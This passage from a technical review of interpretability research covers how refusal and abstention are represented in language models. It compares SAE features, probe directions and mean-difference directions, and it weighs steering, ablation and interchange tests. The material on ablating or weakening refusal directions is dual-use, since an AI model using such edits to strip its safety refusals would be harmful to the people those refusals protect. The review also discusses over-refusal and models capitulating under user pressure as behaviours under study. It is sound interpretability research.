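- by how strongly the encoder responded to the direction itself,
- by how closely each decoder row aligned with the direction,
- by the difference in activation between the 147 abstentions and 402 wrong answers.

All three rankings are correlational. Together they gave high ranks to a group of features for the tone and style of the reply, including hedging, official language, polite phrasing and apology. Only one feature was in the top eight of all three lists, and its decoder row promotes the word "As".

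| Feature | Active on abstentions | Active on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Hedging | 82% | 12% |
| Official language | 97% | 40% |
| Opening "As" | 100% | 49% |

The opening feature ranked fourth by activation difference among the seven register features Kazei describes, and the hedging feature ranked first. The opening feature was also active on about half of the wrong answers, so its activation isn't enough to make the model abstain.

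To test what the opening feature does, Kazei took 30 questions that the model had answered wrongly and added a vector along the feature's decoder direction to the model's activation at the last prompt token. When this vector was less than half as long as the activation, all 30 replies began with an abstention opener. The apology feature was active on 97% of abstentions, but steering along it at the same strengths produced no apologies in 60 replies.

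Kazei concludes that only the opening feature has a causal effect. This is a little too strong, because pushing along the apology feature produced eight abstentions, all beginning with "There", the model's second most common way to start an abstention ("There is no official announcement"). Kazei also describes the evidence on the rest of the group as correlational, so the hedging feature, for example, might matter in a way that this test would miss. The autoencoder was trained on the base model and explained only about half of the variance in these activations, so there could be many causes that it doesn't represent.

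### Whether the opening word is the decision

A feature that produces the first words of a refusal is an output feature, and the refusal may be determined elsewhere in the model. Methods that select features by their effect on the first token are especially likely to find output features. Kazei trained a direction only to make the opening words more likely. That direction had a cosine similarity of 0.64 with the opening feature but only 0.22 with the direction that had separated abstentions from wrong answers.

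Kazei's own control supports the objection. All 30 steered replies began like abstentions, but only about 30% went on to abstain. The rest gave an answer, as in "As of 2024, the film was directed by…". Forcing the model to begin with "As", without changing its activations, made it abstain on 37% of the same questions, and forcing it to begin with "No" made it abstain on 27%. With 30 questions, these rates are too close to distinguish, so this test doesn't show that steering the feature does more than supplying the first word would.

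By contrast, when the unedited model abstained, it began with the same words and completed the abstention. Something besides the opening must therefore lead the model to complete a natural abstention. It could be another part of the model's internal state or the question itself, since the model had tried to answer one set of questions and not the other.

The opening still affects whether the model abstains. When Kazei pushed the other way on questions where the model would have abstained, most replies became wrong answers. Random directions of the same size left at least 29 of 30 abstentions in place. If the opening only reflected a decision stored elsewhere, the model should usually have abstained in different words. A language model's first token influences the tokens that follow, so a feature that controls it can cause a refusal without being the reason for it. In some other models, features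 that respond to familiar names seem closer to the reason, because they suppress this kind of abstention.

Yeo and colleagues' results support the same conclusion for safety refusals. Selecting features only by their effect on the first token worked poorly when a classifier judged the whole reply. Their harm features come earlier in the process and may help explain why a model refuses one request and answers another. An output feature is less useful for that because it can be involved in both justified refusals and over-refusals.

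The same limitation would affect attempts to correct over-refusal. Weakening an output feature on every prompt would probably reduce refusal of both harmful and harmless requests, just as strengthening one increased both in He and colleagues' test. Weakening a feature for an alarming but harmless topic would be more targeted, but it would help only with requests on that topic.

The feature that He and colleagues chose may also work mainly through the reply's opening words, since they selected it using the text of a refusal and scored replies by matching phrases. Kazei's control would be easy to repeat here by starting every reply with "I'm sorry" and letting the model continue. If this produced as many real refusals as steering did, the feature would add little beyond those opening words.

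## Whether better discrimination predicts a larger effect

In Kazei's experiment, the feature that could start an abstention ranked only fourth by activation difference, but one exception doesn't rule out a general tendency. If components that separate two groups of prompts more accurately usually have larger effects, a researcher with a thousand candidates should still test the best separators first.

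Most of the evidence on whether better discrimination predicts a larger effect concerns behaviours other than refusal. The answer depends on whether researchers compare directions at one layer, layers in one model, different models or individual prompts.

### Between a classifier and the mean difference

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared directions that differ in only one parameter. They studied truthfulness using true and false answers, and sentiment using positive and negative reviews, in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters.

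At one end of their range is the mean difference Δμ, the same subtraction as the harm contrast. It ignores how much activations vary within each group, so it can depend heavily on a coordinate where the averages differ but the groups overlap. A classifier separates the groups better by giving noisy coordinates less weight:

w(λ) = (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ, rescaled to length 1.

The matrix Σ is the covariance of the activations within the groups, and I is the identity matrix. When λ is very large, Σ hardly matters and w is the mean difference. As λ shrinks, w gives less weight to the noisy coordinates. At λ = 0, if Σ is known exactly, w is the Fisher discriminant, a standard linear classifier. Sadeghi and Becker express λ as a multiple of τ, the average variance per dimension within the groups.

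A constructed example with two coordinates shows why the best classifier may steer badly. On the first coordinate, the group means differ by 3 and the standard deviation is 6. On the second, the means differ by 1 and the standard deviation is 0.5. The table's last two columns show how far one unit of steering moves the coordinate that the model uses.

| λ | Direction | AUROC | Effect if the model uses coordinate 1 | Effect if the model uses coordinate 2 |
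|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.02, 1.00) | 0.93 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| τ | (0.71, 0.70) | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Very large | (0.95, 0.32) | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.32 |

The best classifier is almost useless for steering if the model uses the first coordinate, but it is the best choice if the model uses the second. The AUROC is the same in both cases, so only an intervention can show which coordinate the model uses.

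Sadeghi and Becker steered along 14 directions, ranging from the one at λ = 0.001τ to the mean difference. Because stronger steering could make any direction look better, they compared the directions at strengths that caused equal changes in the model's next-token predictions on 200 unrelated sentences.

In all six combinations of model and concept, the direction that best classified the concept differed from the one that best steered it. Classification was best near λ = τ, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. Steering was best with λ between 10τ and 316τ, where the direction is much closer to the mean difference. The table gives the ranges of λ/τ that were statistically indistinguishable from the best, and the steering effect at λ = τ as a fraction of the mean difference's effect.

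| Concept and model | Best for reading | Best for steering | Effect at λ = τ | Effect at λ = τ, matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, Llama | 1–3 | 316 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 1 | 100–316 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.3–1 | 32 | 0.64 | 1.30 |
| Sentiment, Llama | 3 | 32 | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 3 | 32 | 0.79 | 0.34 |
| Sentiment, Gemma | 1 | 10–32 | 1.00 | 0.54 |

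The last column comes from a control in which the texts used to find the directions matched the steering prompts. In the main experiment they differed. For sentiment, the researchers computed the directions from up to 120 words of a review but steered on the first 24 words plus a closing phrase. Matching the texts made the near-classifier direction much weaker for sentiment. Unexpectedly, that direction beat the mean difference for truthfulness in Gemma, mostly because the mean difference lost about two thirds of its effect.

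Much of the pattern can be explained by assuming that only the part of a push along the mean difference changes behaviour. A direction's effect then depends on its cosine with the mean difference and on how hard the model can be pushed along it before side effects reach the limit. This rule correctly predicted where steering would work best in all six cases, but it underestimated the effects in Gemma and some of the effects for sentiment, so other parts of the push must matter there too.

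For refusal, this favours simple contrasts over trained classifiers. Schwarz's classifiers separated matched harmful and harmless prompts much better than the AdvBench–Alpaca direction did, which is no reason to expect them to steer better. Miao and colleagues' refusal probe for Qwen3 also supports this, since it was highly accurate but steering along it produced no more refusals than steering along a random direction.

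The support is indirect because Sadeghi and Becker computed all their directions from the formula above and warn that the results may not apply to trained classifiers. A direction can steer well and still be confounded by topic.

In their test closest to refusal, they steered the models towards answering "unknown" to factual questions that the models had answered wrongly and inconsistently. The mean difference raised abstention by 44 percentage points in Llama, 30 in Qwen and 18 in Gemma. The classifier direction raised it by 32, 28 and 18 points, so it was clearly worse only in Llama. The selected classifiers had λ as high as 32τ, so they may have been closer to the mean difference than the best truthfulness classifiers were.

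### Comparing layers

A researcher might instead use accuracy to choose a layer. Sadeghi and Becker measured accuracy and steering at ten depths but did not report the correlation between them. In Llama, from layer 12 upwards, the AUROC for truthfulness stayed between 0.937 and 0.960, while the effect of steering along the mean difference fell from 0.43 to 0.01. For sentiment, the AUROC fell from 0.979 at layer 12 to 0.964 at layer 28, but the steering effect rose from 0.46 to 1.14.

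Across those seven layers, the rank correlation between accuracy and steering effect is 0.89 for truthfulness and −0.50 for sentiment. Adding the three earlier layers changes these to 0.55 and 0.31. Over all ten layers, the correlation ranges from about 0.3 to 0.8 across combinations of model and concept. It is positive in every case partly because the earliest layer has both low accuracy and almost no steering effect.

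These correlations are rough. The limit on side effects differed between layers, and accuracy was measured for the best classifier at each layer, while steering was measured for the mean difference. Many of the AUROC differences among the later layers are also within the margin of error. Accuracy may help rule out layers where the concept is still poorly represented, but it is little help in choosing which of the remaining layers to edit.

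Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis (2026), in *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix*, report similarly mixed results for speech recognition. They trained classifiers to detect a speaker's sex, age group or accent from a model's activations. They steered recordings from a group with more transcription errors towards a group with fewer, and measured the change in errors. For four settings, they calculated the correlation across layers between classifier accuracy and the benefit of steering.

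| Model and attribute | Steering direction | Rank correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper, sex | Mean difference | 0.004 | 0.99 |
| Whisper, sex | Classifier | −0.29 | 0.16 |
| HuBERT, age, first dataset | Mean difference | 0.64 | 0.001 |
| HuBERT, age, second dataset | Classifier | 0.51 | 0.01 |

In Whisper, the best layer for detecting sex was 9, but the best for steering was 23. In HuBERT's first setting, the best layers were 13 for detection and 12 for steering. One possible reason is that Whisper's error rates for the two sexes differed by only 0.8 percentage points, so steering had little to correct. This can't be the whole explanation, because HuBERT's second setting had an even smaller gap of 0.6 points and still showed a positive correlation.

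The benefits were tiny. In 22 follow-up tests, no edit reduced the error rate by as much as 0.7 percentage points. For the correlations, Bourrel and colleagues also used the best result from several steering strengths at each layer, which makes the ranking more sensitive to noise.

They also used classifiers to check whether an edit had worked. In one test on a third model, steering recordings of men towards women raised the share that the next layer's classifier labelled female from 8% to almost 100%. The word error rate rose slightly, from 36.76% to 36.88%. By the last layer, the classifier labelled about 40% of the recordings female with or without the edit, so later layers had largely undone the change. Similarly, an edit might move activations towards those of harmful prompts without making the model refuse, and a study that measures only the movement could wrongly report success.

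### One successful ablation in three models

*A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (Aamir and Bin Adil, 2026) provides the main evidence that better discrimination predicts a larger effect. Aamir and Bin Adil studied models that answered a factual question correctly and then abandoned the answer when the user objected. For each model, they took the average activations when it switched to a wrong answer and subtracted the average when it kept its answer. They compared cases with the same question, so its difficulty could not produce the difference.

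Before collecting data, they set an AUROC of 0.70 as the minimum for a usable direction. They then ablated the directions in three models and measured how often each model switched from a correct answer to a wrong one.

| Model | AUROC | Change in switching (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 | −2.1 | −5.9 to +2.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 | +1.4 | −2.0 to +4.8 |
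| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | −4.8 | −8.3 to −1.2 |

Ablation had a clear effect only for the direction with the highest AUROC, where it reduced switching by about a quarter. The direction in the smallest model separated the two outcomes better than chance, but ablating it had no detectable effect. Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that a probe's quality predicts its causal relevance, while statistical significance does not.

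Three models are too few to establish the first claim. Even if accuracy and effect were unrelated, there would be a one in three chance that the one successful ablation was in the model with the highest AUROC. The estimated effects also don't increase steadily with AUROC. The Qwen-1.5B result is compatible with an effect as large as the one in Qwen-7B, so the only clear difference is between Qwen-7B and Llama, which also differ in family and training. Qwen2.5-14B passed the threshold with an AUROC of 0.720 and would have been a useful fourth case, but the researchers deferred its ablation to limit spending.

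The AUROC values may also partly reflect the wording of the objections. Qwen-7B switched more often after plain doubt than after an emotional appeal, so a direction that tracked the type of objection could partly predict switching. Aamir and Bin Adil found signs of this confound in the first layer's attention heads, which they argue are too early to represent the model's decision. The signs were strongest in Qwen-7B, which also had the highest AUROC. In that model, 57% of first-layer heads separated the two outcomes better than their individual chance thresholds, compared with 25% in the middle layers.

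### Confidence and effect on individual questions

A classifier might not predict which prompts a direction will affect, even if the direction works on average. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, examined this with medical exam questions. The study targeted an error called overthinking, in which Llama-3.1-8B answered a question correctly in at least six of ten attempts but got it wrong in a long chain of reasoning.

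A classifier distinguished overthinking from other errors with 71.6% accuracy, compared with 66.7% for always guessing the more common type. The paper's abstract lists 71.6% as the balanced accuracy, which weights both types equally, but the detailed results list the balanced accuracy as 62.3%. The signal is much weaker than in most studies of harm and refusal.

Liu tried to correct the errors with 29 steering configurations on up to 1,273 test questions, and none reliably improved accuracy. The correlation between the classifier's confidence on a question and the effect of steering on that question was −0.002, which, taken at face value, means that confidence did not predict which questions steering would help.

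That figure is hard to interpret because Liu doesn't report how many questions it covers or how the effect was calculated. Random variation in the answers could also hide a relationship. In one typical configuration, 32% of the wrong answers became right and 17% of the right answers became wrong, leaving overall accuracy almost unchanged. Some of those answers would probably have changed anyway, since the model sampled its words and its accuracy without steering varied from 64.0% to 67.4% between runs.

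A stronger classifier separated overthinking from correct answers with 81.5% accuracy, but steering along its direction raised the model's accuracy by only 1.5 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. At twice the strength, the model's accuracy fell by 3.8 points. A study that tested only one strength could have found either no significant effect or a harmful one with the same classifier.

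Although the direction failed to correct errors, it did affect the answers, unlike neuron A in the four-neuron example. Ablating the mean difference between correct answers and overthinking errors lowered accuracy by 3.6 points. On a subset of 300 questions, it lowered accuracy by 3.9 points, while ablating random directions raised accuracy by 0.3 points on average across ten directions, with a largest drop of 2.0 points.

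Liu favors the explanation that the error signal is entangled with the computation needed to answer the question, so an edit to one disrupts the other. Liu says another explanation fits equally well, namely that correct reasoning requires the direction itself. As evidence of entanglement, the paper reports that 88% of the overthinking direction is shared with other kinds of error. This shows that the error types resemble each other, but it doesn't show that they share a direction with the reasoning behind correct answers. The damage from ablation is better evidence of overlap with correct reasoning.

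Sadeghi and Becker's abstention results suggest that how close the model already is to giving a different reply better predicts the effect of steering on individual prompts. They counted a wrong answer as uncertain if it recurred in at most two of five further samples, and as confident if it recurred in at least four. Steering towards "unknown" raised abstention by 18 to 44 percentage points on uncertain errors but by only 2 to 5 on confident ones. Random directions also affected uncertain errors more, but their effects were much smaller. The classifier distinguished the two kinds of error no better than the model's uncertainty about the first token of its answer did.

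The refusal margin could play the same role for refusal. If steering adds 1 to the margin, the model will now refuse a prompt that was at −0.5 but still answer one that was at −6, even if a classifier is equally confident that both are harmful. In this example, how well the classifier's confidence predicts which prompts change from answered to refused would depend on how closely it tracks the margin.

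### What carries over to refusal

Refusal may be easier to steer than medical reasoning. To check that the steering code worked, Liu built a direction from 20 harmful and 20 benign prompts and tested it on 50 borderline ones. The unedited model refused 4 of the 50, and steering towards refusal increased this to 9 at the best setting. Liu attributes the difference from the medical results to timing, because refusal is largely determined at the first token, while a medical answer depends on a long chain of reasoning. This is plausible, although refusal may be determined later in a model that writes out its reasoning before replying.

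Liu also suggests that refusal is steerable because its direction is almost entirely specific to refusal, scoring 0.999 out of 1. But this score only measures how little the direction overlaps with the average of the three medical error directions. A random direction would also score almost 1, so the score doesn't show that the refusal direction is separate from the model's other computations, and it can't be used to predict whether steering will work.

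Accuracy is even less useful for predicting a direction's effect on refusal when the prompts are easy to separate. Schwarz's harm directions all scored nearly perfectly on the easy test, so their scores differed too little to compare with their effects. Their scores on matched prompts varied more, but each direction came from a different model. Nguyen and colleagues' comparison of layers doesn't answer the question either, because the layers with the largest normalised contrast also received the longest steering vectors.

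A direct test would apply Sadeghi and Becker's method to matched harmful and harmless requests. It would measure how much each direction changes the refusal margin at the same level of side effects, and how often the model then refuses harmless prompts that sound alarming. A direction near the mean difference might produce the most refusals, while one closer to the classifier's direction might be better at refusing only the harmful requests.

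## Testing features at the values they take on ordinary inputs

Standard steering can push a feature far beyond the values it takes on ordinary prompts, so Che and Li distrust it as evidence that the model uses the feature. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026), vectors strong enough to make a model perform a chosen task were much larger than the natural changes in its activations. In Llama, the vector built for the task had an effect of 0.82 on a normalised scale, while four comparison vectors of the same length had effects of at most 0.09. In Qwen, the task vector had an effect of 0.54, but three of the comparison vectors had larger effects, from 0.61 to 0.67. Successful steering in Qwen was therefore poor evidence that the chosen vector represented the task.

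*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) goes further and proves that a steered activation almost surely differs from every activation that a prompt could produce. But the proof concerns exact matches, so it would presumably apply to even very slight steering, and it doesn't show whether the mismatch affects the model's reply.

### A pathway that only the edit switches on

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how an edit can give the right answer by the wrong route. Their example is a network that returns whatever number it receives. From an input x it computes three hidden values, then an output y:

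h = (x, 0, x), y = 0·h₁ + 2h₂ + h₃.

Only the third value carries the number from the input to the output. The first varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and the second could change the output but is always zero.

On input 1, the network gives h = (1, 0, 1). We patch in part of the activation for input 5, which is (5, 0, 5), replacing only the component along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2. The two activations have components 1/√2 and 5/√2 along v, so the patch adds (4/√2)v = (2, 2, 0). The activation becomes (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This matches the output for input 5, although v has no h₃ component. The patch works because the difference in h₁ determines its size, and it changes h₂ from 0 to 2.

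Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2, on a task where the model must choose the correct one of two names. They measured how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name, with 100% meaning the preference was gone. Patching a whole MLP layer slightly strengthened the preference (−8%), but patching one trained direction within that layer reduced it by 46.7%. When they removed the part of the direction that has no effect on the layer's output, the reduction fell to 13.5%. A direction they trained in the residual stream had an effect of 140.7%, and the same removal only lowered it to 127.5%. They argue that residual-stream directions are less prone to the problem, which is reassuring for refusal research because most refusal directions are in the residual stream.

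Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling this an illusion. They calculate that removing the ignored part would also weaken a patch along h₃, reducing the change from 4 to 0.8 in the example above. However, they don't rescale the shortened vector to length 1. With rescaling, the patch keeps its full effect for h₃, but also for v, so the toy network is a poor test of the method in either case. Their objection to the GPT-2 result is stronger. Patching the MLP direction changed the model's choice of name only 4.2% of the time, which they regard as a failure to find anything relevant.

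Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that, to first order, the effects of a layer's orthogonal parts add up to the effect of the whole layer. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposite effect. For the GPT-2 layer, the effect of the rest would be about −55%. They also found that training a direction to produce the largest possible effect tends to select parts whose effect exceeds that of the whole layer, and that changing only the training target removed most of the excess. A plain harm contrast involves no such training, but Wollschläger and colleagues' optimised refusal directions do.

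It is uncertain how often real edits work through hidden pathways. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted such pathways in four language models, and the pathways stayed inactive on every test prompt. On a pronoun task, an edited activation's distance from the nearest ordinary one was a poor way to detect edits that had succeeded through a planted pathway. Its AUROC was 0.21 to 0.46, which is worse than chance, because those edits tended to look more ordinary than the others.

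Liu and Chen also tested models without planted pathways. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful edits relied on later units being outside their natural range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for one kind of trained edit on a grammar task. Their check works poorly on pathways whose units each stay within range, so the true rates could be higher.

### Changing a fact where the model doesn't store it

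Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) asked in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* whether a fact is best edited where the model stores it. They used 652 facts that GPT-J (6 billion parameters) could recall. To locate each fact, they added noise to the subject's name, restored the original activations around one layer at a time, and measured how much the probability of the right answer recovered. They then edited the weights at various layers to make the model give a false answer.

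At layer 6, the usual place for these edits, the correlation between recovery and editing success was −0.13. In most layers it was near zero. Layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in editing success, and adding the recovery measure raised the figure only to 94.8%.

The average editing score was above 96% at every layer except the last, which left little variance to explain within most layers. This makes the correlations less informative, but edits succeeded even at layers where the recovery measure showed little sign of the fact. Makelov and colleagues suggest this could happen because a weight edit can also create a pathway that the model didn't use before.

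If refusal works the same way, an edit that installs it at some layer is weak evidence that the model normally computes refusal there.

### Installation, removal and downstream rescue

Che and Li try to avoid these problems by setting a feature only to values recorded on natural inputs. They start with two matched inputs: a target c₁, on which the model is more likely to show the behaviour, and a comparison c₀, on which it is less likely to. The feature has the value Z₁ on the target and Z₀ on the comparison. Y(c, z) is the behaviour on input c when the feature is set to z. The natural contrast is the average difference between the two unedited inputs:

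Δ = mean of Y(c₁, Z₁) − Y(c₀, Z₀).

The three tests express the effect of an edit as a fraction.

- Installation copies the target's value into the comparison input: mean of [Y(c₀, Z₁) − Y(c₀, Z₀)] / Δ.
- Removal copies the comparison's value into the target input: mean of [Y(c₁, Z₁) − Y(c₁, Z₀)] / Δ.
- Downstream rescue first makes an edit at an earlier point that changes both the feature and the behaviour, then restores the feature to Z₁ while leaving the earlier edit in place. If the behaviour averages Y₁ on the unedited target, Y_U after the earlier edit and Y_R after the restoration, the fraction is (Y_R − Y_U) / (Y₁ − Y_U).

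Installation measures a feature's sufficiency, while removal and rescue both measure how much the model uses it. Che and Li take the larger of the removal and rescue scores because either test can miss a real dependence.

Here is a constructed pair. The behaviour is the model's score for "is" minus its score for "are" as the next word.

| Run | Feature value | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "The nurses", unedited | 1 | −3 |
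| "The nurses", singular value installed | 6 | 2 |
| "The nurse", unedited | 6 | 4 |
| "The nurse", singular value removed | 1 | 0.5 |
| "The nurse", earlier edit | 2 | 1 |
| "The nurse", earlier edit, feature restored | 6 | 3 |

The natural contrast is 4 − (−3) = 7. Installing the feature raises the score by 5, so the sufficiency is 5/7 = 0.71. Removing it lowers the score by 3.5, which is 0.5 of the contrast. Restoring the feature after the earlier edit recovers 2 of the 3 points that the edit removed, so rescue is 2/3 = 0.67, which is also the strength of use.

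### A feature for unknown entities

Che and Li's main case is knowledge abstention in Gemma 2 2B. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2025) had identified an SAE feature that is more active on the names of films, cities, songs and basketball players that the model knows nothing about. On a held-out set, the feature separated unknown names from known ones with an AUROC of 0.745. Steering strongly along it raised the abstention rate on 400 questions about unknown entities from 33% to 79%.

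Che and Li then set the feature to fixed values on 400 new questions. The natural value was about 15.5, the 95th percentile of the feature's ordinary activations in a development set. The high value was about 118, which the published steering reaches. Without editing, the feature reached at most 31.7 on the new questions.

| Setting | Abstentions out of 400 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 148 | – |
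| Natural value | 154 | +1.5 points |
| High value | 196 | +12.0 points |

The 1.5-point change isn't statistically significant. The fair comparison is with the 12-point change from the high value, because both edits changed only one token, while the 46-point change from steering came from editing several. Even in that comparison, most of the effect at this token appears only when the feature is almost four times as active as it is on any of these questions.

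Steering may also have affected other features. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) reports that steering along an SAE feature activates other features with similar decoder directions, which makes the behaviour easier to trigger if those features promote it too.

The interchange tests used 148 pairs, each with one known and one unknown entity. Installing the feature's value from the question about the unknown entity into the question about the known one produced 0.12 of the natural contrast, and removal eliminated 0.07. The interval for installation runs from −0.10 to 0.34, which rules out the feature carrying most of the contrast but leaves open that it carries none or about a third.

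A second published feature, which is more active on known entities, failed a more precise test. Questions used either an entity's common name or a rare alias, such as "BFP4F" for the game Battlefield Play4Free. The model was 11.2 percentage points more accurate with the common name. Copying the whole residual-stream activation at the name's last token from one version of a question to the other recovered 10.6 points, but copying only this feature's value changed accuracy by −0.2 points. The activation at that token therefore contained the relevant information, but this feature didn't carry it.

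### Known–unknown directions in Llama and Gemma

A single SAE feature might fail because the autoencoder splits one concept across many features. Che and Li therefore also tested whole directions, which they built by subtracting the mean activation on known entities from the mean on unknown ones, the same method used for the harm contrast. The table shows how many questions the models abstained on.

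| Run | Llama 3.1 8B (of 400) | Gemma 2 2B (of 148) |
|---|---|---|
| Known entity, unedited | 120 | 45 |
| Known entity, unknown value installed | 280 | 56 |
| Unknown entity, unedited | 299 | 86 |
| Unknown entity, known value copied in | 287 | 61 |
| Unknown entity, earlier edit | 249 | 64 |
| Unknown entity, earlier edit, direction restored | 262 | 66 |

In Llama, the natural contrast is 179 abstentions (299 − 120). Installation adds 160 (0.89 of the contrast), but removal takes away only 12 (0.07). Rescue recovers 13 of the 50 abstentions lost to the earlier edit (0.26). In Gemma, removal has a larger effect than installation: it takes away 25 of 41 abstentions (0.61), while installation adds 11 (0.27). Rescue recovers 2 of 22 (0.09).

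One explanation is that Llama has backup components, like the two heads that could each trigger a refusal. Gemma may need several components together, so removing one prevents abstention but adding one doesn't cause it.

The pattern could also arise because the effects are measured by counting replies. Suppose a model abstains whenever some internal score is above zero, and copying the direction's value always moves that score by 2. If the score is −1 on the known entity and 5 on the unknown one, installation raises the first to 1 and the model abstains, while removal lowers the second to 3 and the model still abstains. Measured in replies, installation has an effect of 1 and removal has an effect of 0, but measured in scores, each closes 2/6 = 0.33 of the gap between the entities. With scores of −5 and 1, the replies would show Gemma's pattern. Neither case involves a backup component. Measuring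 the difference between the scores for abstaining and answering openings, as the refusal margin does for refusal, would help separate these explanations.

### Subject–verb agreement

The positive case comes from Pythia-70M, a very small model. Earlier research had identified SAE features that affect whether the model prefers a singular or a plural verb, and Che and Li treated 147 of them as one set. They tested the set on 232 pairs of phrases with nouns that research hadn't used. Installation reproduced 94.6% of the natural contrast, removal eliminated 95.1% of it, and rescue reversed 87.7% of the earlier edit. The effects were much smaller for random sets of features that were active equally often.

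High scores are therefore possible, but the comparison with abstention is uneven. Che and Li edited 147 features after each of Pythia's six layers, whereas in the abstention tests they edited one feature or direction at a single layer. The last of the six edits changes the model's final activation, where copying the whole vector would reproduce the other phrase's scores exactly. The result would be more impressive if it held without edits after the last layer or two.

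The results also depended on how Che and Li wrote the values into the model. The figures above come from multiplying the change in each feature by its decoder row and adding the result to the activation. Re-encoding the edited activation doesn't give exactly the requested feature values, so they also tried an edit that produces those values exactly.

| Test | Decoder edit | Edit that matches the encoder |
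|---|---|---|
| Installation | 0.946 | 0.799 |
| Removal | 0.951 | 0.981 |
| Rescue | 0.877 | 0.560 |

Installation and rescue were weaker with the second edit, although it matched the requested values far more closely. Later layers take the residual stream as input, not the autoencoder's output, so two edits can agree on every selected feature and still affect those layers differently. Saying that a feature "took its natural value" is therefore incomplete without the method used to set it.

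Even when a feature is set to a value from a real prompt, the rest of the activation comes from a different prompt, and the combination may never occur naturally. Che and Li acknowledge this. In Liu and Chen's hardest planted pathways, every unit was in its normal range and only the combination was unusual. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) adds that an edit can seem harmless in some contexts and change behaviour in others, so a test on one kind of prompt can miss side effects.

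### A refusal direction at natural values

Che and Li used refusal to check that their tests could detect an effect. They used Arditi and colleagues' method to build a refusal direction in Gemma 2 2B from pairs of prompts that differed only in an instruction to answer or to refuse. They then edited the activation at one layer and one token in each of 100 new prompts. Setting the activation's component along this direction to its average on the refusal prompts raised the refusal rate by 29 percentage points (95% interval 18 to 39). Setting it to its average on the answer prompts lowered the rate by 6 points (2 to 11). A broader edit of the same direction lowered it far more.

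So a refusal direction of this type can promote refusal at a value it takes on ordinary inputs. The unknown-entity feature could not clearly do this for abstention. Che and Li don't report the natural contrast for these prompts, but it can't be more than 100 points, so installation must reproduce at least 0.29 of it. That is more than twice the estimate for the entity feature, though close to the 0.27 for Gemma's known–unknown direction. Part of the difference between the two published cases may therefore come from using a whole direction in one and a single SAE feature in the other, not from a difference between refusal and abstention.

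However, these prompts contained an instruction to refuse. The direction may represent that instruction or a general decision not to answer, and neither is necessarily involved when the model refuses a request about explosives. Zhao and colleagues' evidence that refusal and harm are separate at the last template token makes it plausible that the same direction is also involved in such refusals, but Che and Li's result doesn't establish this.

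The small effect of removal is also ambiguous. The model may compute refusal at several layers and tokens, so an edit at one of them would leave the rest intact. The larger effect of the broader edit is consistent with this, but that edit also changes much more of the model and may push more activations outside their natural range.

### When other components compensate

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) reviews several cases in which other components seemed to make up for part of the effect of a removal. When researchers removed attention heads that promote the right name in GPT-2, backup heads took over and heads that normally oppose that name opposed it less strongly. The term "hydra effect" comes from work on compensation between whole layers in a 7-billion-parameter version of the language model Chinchilla. Rushing and Nanda traced part of such compensation to normalisation, which rescales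 the residual stream and so can amplify what remains after a removal.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* argues that much of this apparent repair comes from opposing components that are already active in the unedited model, not from a reaction to damage. Suppose a head adds 4 to the refusal margin and a later component always subtracts a quarter of what the head adds. Together they contribute 3. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the margin falls by 3 instead of 4. A researcher who expected a drop of 4 might conclude that the model had repaired some of the damage, although the later component followed the same rule before and after the removal.

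A backup that becomes active only when a head is missing could explain why installation was so much stronger than removal in Che and Li's tests on Llama, because it would weaken removal but not installation. Opposition can't explain this gap. In the example of opposition, installing the head's contribution raises the margin by 3 and removing it lowers the margin by 3, so the two tests agree and neither understates the head's total effect. The before-and-after recordings that could reveal a hydra effect would also test the backup explanation.

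### Declining for ignorance and refusing for harm

Whether results about knowledge abstention apply to safety refusals depends on how much the two have in common. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, compared the two using 213 sets of four prompts. The prompts in each set shared a topic and included one that the model should decline for lack of knowledge, one that it should refuse for safety, and an answerable version of each. In six models, the directions for the two kinds of refusal had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most similar.

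Classifiers trained to separate the safety refusals from their answerable versions were 80 to 86% accurate on the knowledge prompts, but classifiers trained on the knowledge prompts were only 58 to 63% accurate on the safety prompts. A poor result for a knowledge feature is therefore limited evidence about safety refusal. Son and colleagues also kept only the prompts on which all six models behaved as intended. The shared direction could therefore represent a coming refusal, whatever the reason for it, and part of the safety direction could represent harm.

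Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, found a similar overlap by steering. They built directions for ambiguous questions, missing knowledge and harmful requests, mainly in Qwen3-4B, and each direction also affected how often the model declined for the other reasons. Directions built from pairs that shared a sentence template had larger effects than directions of the same length built from separate datasets. This supports using matched prompts, although the harm pairs were only loosely matched. One pair replaced picking a lock with planning meals, which changed the topic as well as the harm.

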